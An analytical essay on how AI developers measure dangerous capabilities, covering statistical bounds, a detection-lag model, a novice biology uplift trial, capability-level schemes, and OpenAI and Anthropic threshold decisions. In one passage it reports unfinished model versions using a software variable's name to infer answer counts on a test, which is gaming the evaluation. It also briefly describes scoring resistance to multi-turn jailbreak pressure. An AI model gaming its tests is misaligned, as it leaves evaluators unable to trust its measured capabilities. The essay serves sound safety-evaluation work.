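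Suppose a model fails at a task 60 times out of 60. By the usual 95% bound, its success rate could still be nearly 5%. At 5%, a user who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this user's chance was below 5%, the evaluator would need an upper bound of about 0.05% on the success rate, which takes about 5,800 consecutive failures.

A success also needs checking before it counts as valid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it broke into the target partly from memory, by recalling a different published flaw and using that. In a test of protein binding, some unfinished versions of the model used the name of a software variable to work out how many correct answers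 each question had.

One success does not show that a model is reliable. A single success in 60 attempts is compatible with any success rate from 0.04% to 8.9%. Whether such a low rate is dangerous depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An attacker who can test attacks on their own copy of a program can keep trying until one works, but on a monitored network they may be caught after the first failure.

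### How weak tests hide danger

Most developers track the most dangerous capability their tests have found in a model. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models how far this estimate can lag behind the AI's true level. It places all dangers on one scale, y. The AI's true level at time t is y_t, and the estimate ŷ is the highest level at which any test has detected a danger. The test sensitivity r(y) is the rate at which tests detect dangers around level y. The paper assumes that tests never detect a danger above y_t, so the estimate can never be too high.

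To find the distribution of the estimate, divide the range between some level y and the true level y_t into narrow slices of width du. The tests in one slice miss with probability 1 − r(u)du, which is very nearly e^(−r(u)du). The estimate is y or lower only if the tests miss in every slice. Multiplying these probabilities, as in Quick pooling, gives

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

with the integral running from y to y_t. If r has the same value k everywhere, the estimate falls short of the truth by about 1/k on average, once the true level is well above zero. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula makes it negative.)

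When y is set to a danger threshold, the formula gives the chance of missing that the AI has crossed it. Only tests between the threshold and the AI's true level affect this chance, because passing an easier test can't show that the AI has crossed the threshold. The table applies the formula to five of the paper's scenarios, with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and a true level that rises by one unit per time step.

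| Test sensitivity | Crossing still undetected at level 10 | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.005% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.55 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 0.03% | 1.40 |

The average delay can be misleading on its own. It gets shorter when sensitivity drops from 0.5 to 0.1 above level 6, but only because it leaves out the many crossings that the tests never detect.

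Progress can also seem to stop if tests are weak at high levels. If test sensitivity is 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, the average estimate rises only from 5.5 to 6.4 while the true level rises from 6 to 10. Policymakers might relax while the danger is growing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between tests for dangers close to the current estimate, which show the trend, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit the delay in detecting when a threshold is crossed. They also warn that competition between developers could reduce the time and money available for new tests.

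Bova and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They examined real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and found it hard to infer the sensitivity of either group's tests. Real tests can also give false alarms, and the rate at which they miss a danger may change as AI systems improve. Bova and colleagues also note that the greatest risks come from combinations of capabilities, which a single scale can't represent.

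The formula also assumes that a miss on one test doesn't make a miss on the others more likely, which is false for tests that share an elicitation method. If there is a 20% chance that the method suppresses the model's ability on every test, the chance of missing a crossing can't fall below 20%, however many tests the evaluator adds. Evaluators can use the formula to see where gaps in testing do most harm, but not to calculate the miss rate for any actual set of tests.

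### A trial with novices

Testing a model on its own can't show how much it would help a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

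The main measure counted a participant as successful only if they completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial could detect only a very large effect. With five successes in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed 13 (17%) for a significant result at the 5% level on the trial's one-sided test. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from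 6.6% to about 12%.

Help with a step that isn't the bottleneck also barely changes a composite of this kind. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If the difference were real and nothing else changed, completion of the whole sequence would rise from 6.6% to 8.2%, or about one extra person out of 77. Substantial help with the hardest tasks would have shown up much more clearly, and there was no sign of such help.

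After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the statistical model gives 1.32. The estimate is higher because the statistical model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, and the language-model group did better on four of the five. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the 1.32 comes partly from tasks outside the core sequence.

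Progress within the tasks also hints at a benefit. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because the same people took part throughout and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. An analysis of how far each participant got avoids this problem, and gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that there was a benefit. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models probably gave a modest benefit but no large increase in completion, which seems right.

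The conclusion applies to average novices with four hours of training in using language models. Two fifths of the language-model group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, so some may have missed useful help. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The risk may depend on the few most capable users, and an average over 77 people hardly describes them.

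### Levels and profiles

Trials like this are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers mostly have to judge from test scores. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes one way to do this in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. It groups its tests of a capability by difficulty and plots the model's success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. METR's time horizon also uses a threshold, but at a higher success rate. A lower rate suits dangers where occasional success is enough, but it is hard to measure. A model with a true success rate of 10% at some difficulty has a 12% chance of failing all 20 of 20 attempts.

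Irregular accepts that one number per capability loses detail, but it doesn't average across capabilities. For each threat, it lists several alternative sets of minimum capability levels, and it counts a model as posing the threat if the model meets every minimum in any one set. Suppose an attack on a company network requires at least level 2 in writing deceptive emails, in exploiting software flaws and in moving between computers. A model with levels 9, 0 and 0 can't carry out the attack, but one with levels 2, 2 and 2 might, despite its lower average. The weakness of this method is that a model that can do each part separately may still fail to combine them.

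*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for three stages of misuse. The knowledge score estimates the model's ability from multiple-choice questions, using item response theory. The defence score, out of 100, measures how well the model holds out against a user who keeps pressing for dangerous help over several turns. Harm has two scores, the share of harmful requests that get no useful answer and the average severity of the answers the model does give.

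A sum of log-odds, points and percentages would have no meaning, so they don't add these up. They do multiply the two harm numbers to get an expected harm per request, but this product can hide differences between models. A model that answers 10% of requests with a severity of 80 has an expected harm of 8, and so does one that answers 80% with a severity of 10. Yet a persistent user could eventually get severely harmful help from the first model and would get only mildly harmful help from the second.

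In tests of 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, defence scores ranged from 60.2 to 99.6, and models with similar knowledge often differed greatly in defence. Correlations between knowledge, defence and severity were between 0.33 and 0.56. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the three are distinct, but with only 12 models, even a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.86. A stronger reason to score the three separately is that they call for different responses. A developer can improve a model's defences without removing its knowledge, which becomes dangerous again if someone gets past those defences.

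The separate scores still combine several things. Only 304 of the 3,773 knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and the rest cover ordinary science. The defence score counts an empty reply as a refusal, so it includes the effect of any filter between the model and the user. For one model, up to 78.6% of turns had empty replies.

The scores also come from an AI judge, which ranked answers in much the same order as three human experts. But it made the models look both better defended and more harmful, on average scoring defence 23.8 points higher and harm 18.4 points higher than the experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models. A developer who set a safety threshold of, say, 80 points for defence could reach the wrong decision just by replacing the experts with the judge.

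### How developers decide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model has High capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The Astra system card compares scores on four tests with "indicative thresholds" based on the performance of human experts. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates each score with refusals counted as successes.

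| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Scoring refusals differently changes the verdict only on the test of hands-on knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so its scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Counting every refusal as a success is the cautious choice, since it assumes the model knew every answer it refused to give.

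OpenAI treats Astra as High because three of the four scores exceed their thresholds, although it says further laboratory trials could change this classification. All four tests measure similar troubleshooting skills, so the low score on published procedures raises some doubt about those skills but doesn't prove that Astra lacks a necessary one.

The decision that Astra isn't Critical in biology relies on its low test scores. A model is Critical if it can help experts create new threats, or carry out the whole process without people. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests. A version trained not to refuse also scored below the threshold on every test for which OpenAI reports that version's score. This makes refusal an unlikely explanation for the low scores, but poor elicitation could still explain them. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model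 could do. It set the thresholds on three of the tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls those thresholds preliminary. Low scores on these tests are evidence against a Critical capability, but they can't rule one out.

The decision on cybersecurity relies on successes. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said early results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" this level, and by September it had concluded that Astra met the definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the perfect score on ExploitBench might reflect material seen in training, so the company built a new version with 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better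 on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts then set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results are better evidence of Astra's ability to attack well-protected software than a perfect score on a test it may have seen before.

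OpenAI's results don't fully settle whether Astra can attack "many" such systems. Irregular tested Astra separately and, according to OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest and never broke into a fully protected target. Those failures don't invalidate the successes in OpenAI's tests, where Astra had web access and could use up to 64 subordinate agents, but they are a reason to see the designation as a cautious judgement about how far the successes generalise.

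Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't extend capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. If that is true, safeguards that are adequate for the stronger model should be adequate for Opus 4.8 too. This comparative argument avoids measuring an absolute level of capability, but any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over. The comparison also has to hold for each relevant ability, because a model that is weaker on average could still be better at the one step an attacker needs.

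According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has put less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. Critics think leaving so much to judgement is dangerous. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the process behind such decisions "is breaking down".

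### Simple triggers or safety margins

The main argument for a simple trigger, such as "strengthen safeguards if the model passes 20% of these tasks", is that the result is hard to dismiss, because everyone knows in advance what result would require action. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing, since a developer facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then look for evidence to justify doing so. A profile with many entries makes it easier for such a developer to choose the reassuring ones.

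A single total also makes better use of limited data. Sixty failed attempts put an upper limit of about 5% on the overall success rate, but if the evaluator divides them equally among six capabilities, the limit for each is 26%. Separate triggers for many capabilities produce more false alarms. Ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

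But a total score can stay below its threshold while the model acquires the last ability it needs for an attack. Thresholds also go out of date. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three biology tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold, because they may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Separate scores for each ability can show which one has changed and which safeguard would address it.

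A rule can use components and still be fixed in advance, as with Irregular's sets of minimum capabilities. Once the developer has published the sets, anyone with the results can check whether the model meets one. This seems better than either a single average or unrestricted expert judgement, provided that the developer tests each component often enough and also tests the model on the whole task.

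A developer should act before the measured score reaches the level of concern, whichever measure it chooses. Suppose a success rate of 10% would be dangerous, and the evaluator makes 60 independent attempts at equally difficult tasks. If the trigger is six successes (10%), a model whose true rate is 10% will set it off only 56% of the time. Lowering the trigger to two successes raises this to 99%. But a model with a true rate of 3% will then also set it off 54% of the time, leading the developer to adopt safeguards or accept delays that it may not have needed.

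That margin allows only for chance. If better elicitation might double the success rate, the evaluator has to look for models that succeed 5% of the time under test conditions, and even a trigger of two successes would miss 19% of them. A trigger of one success would miss about 5%. The evaluator can calculate the margin for chance, but the margin for elicitation depends on how much better the model might do under untried conditions.
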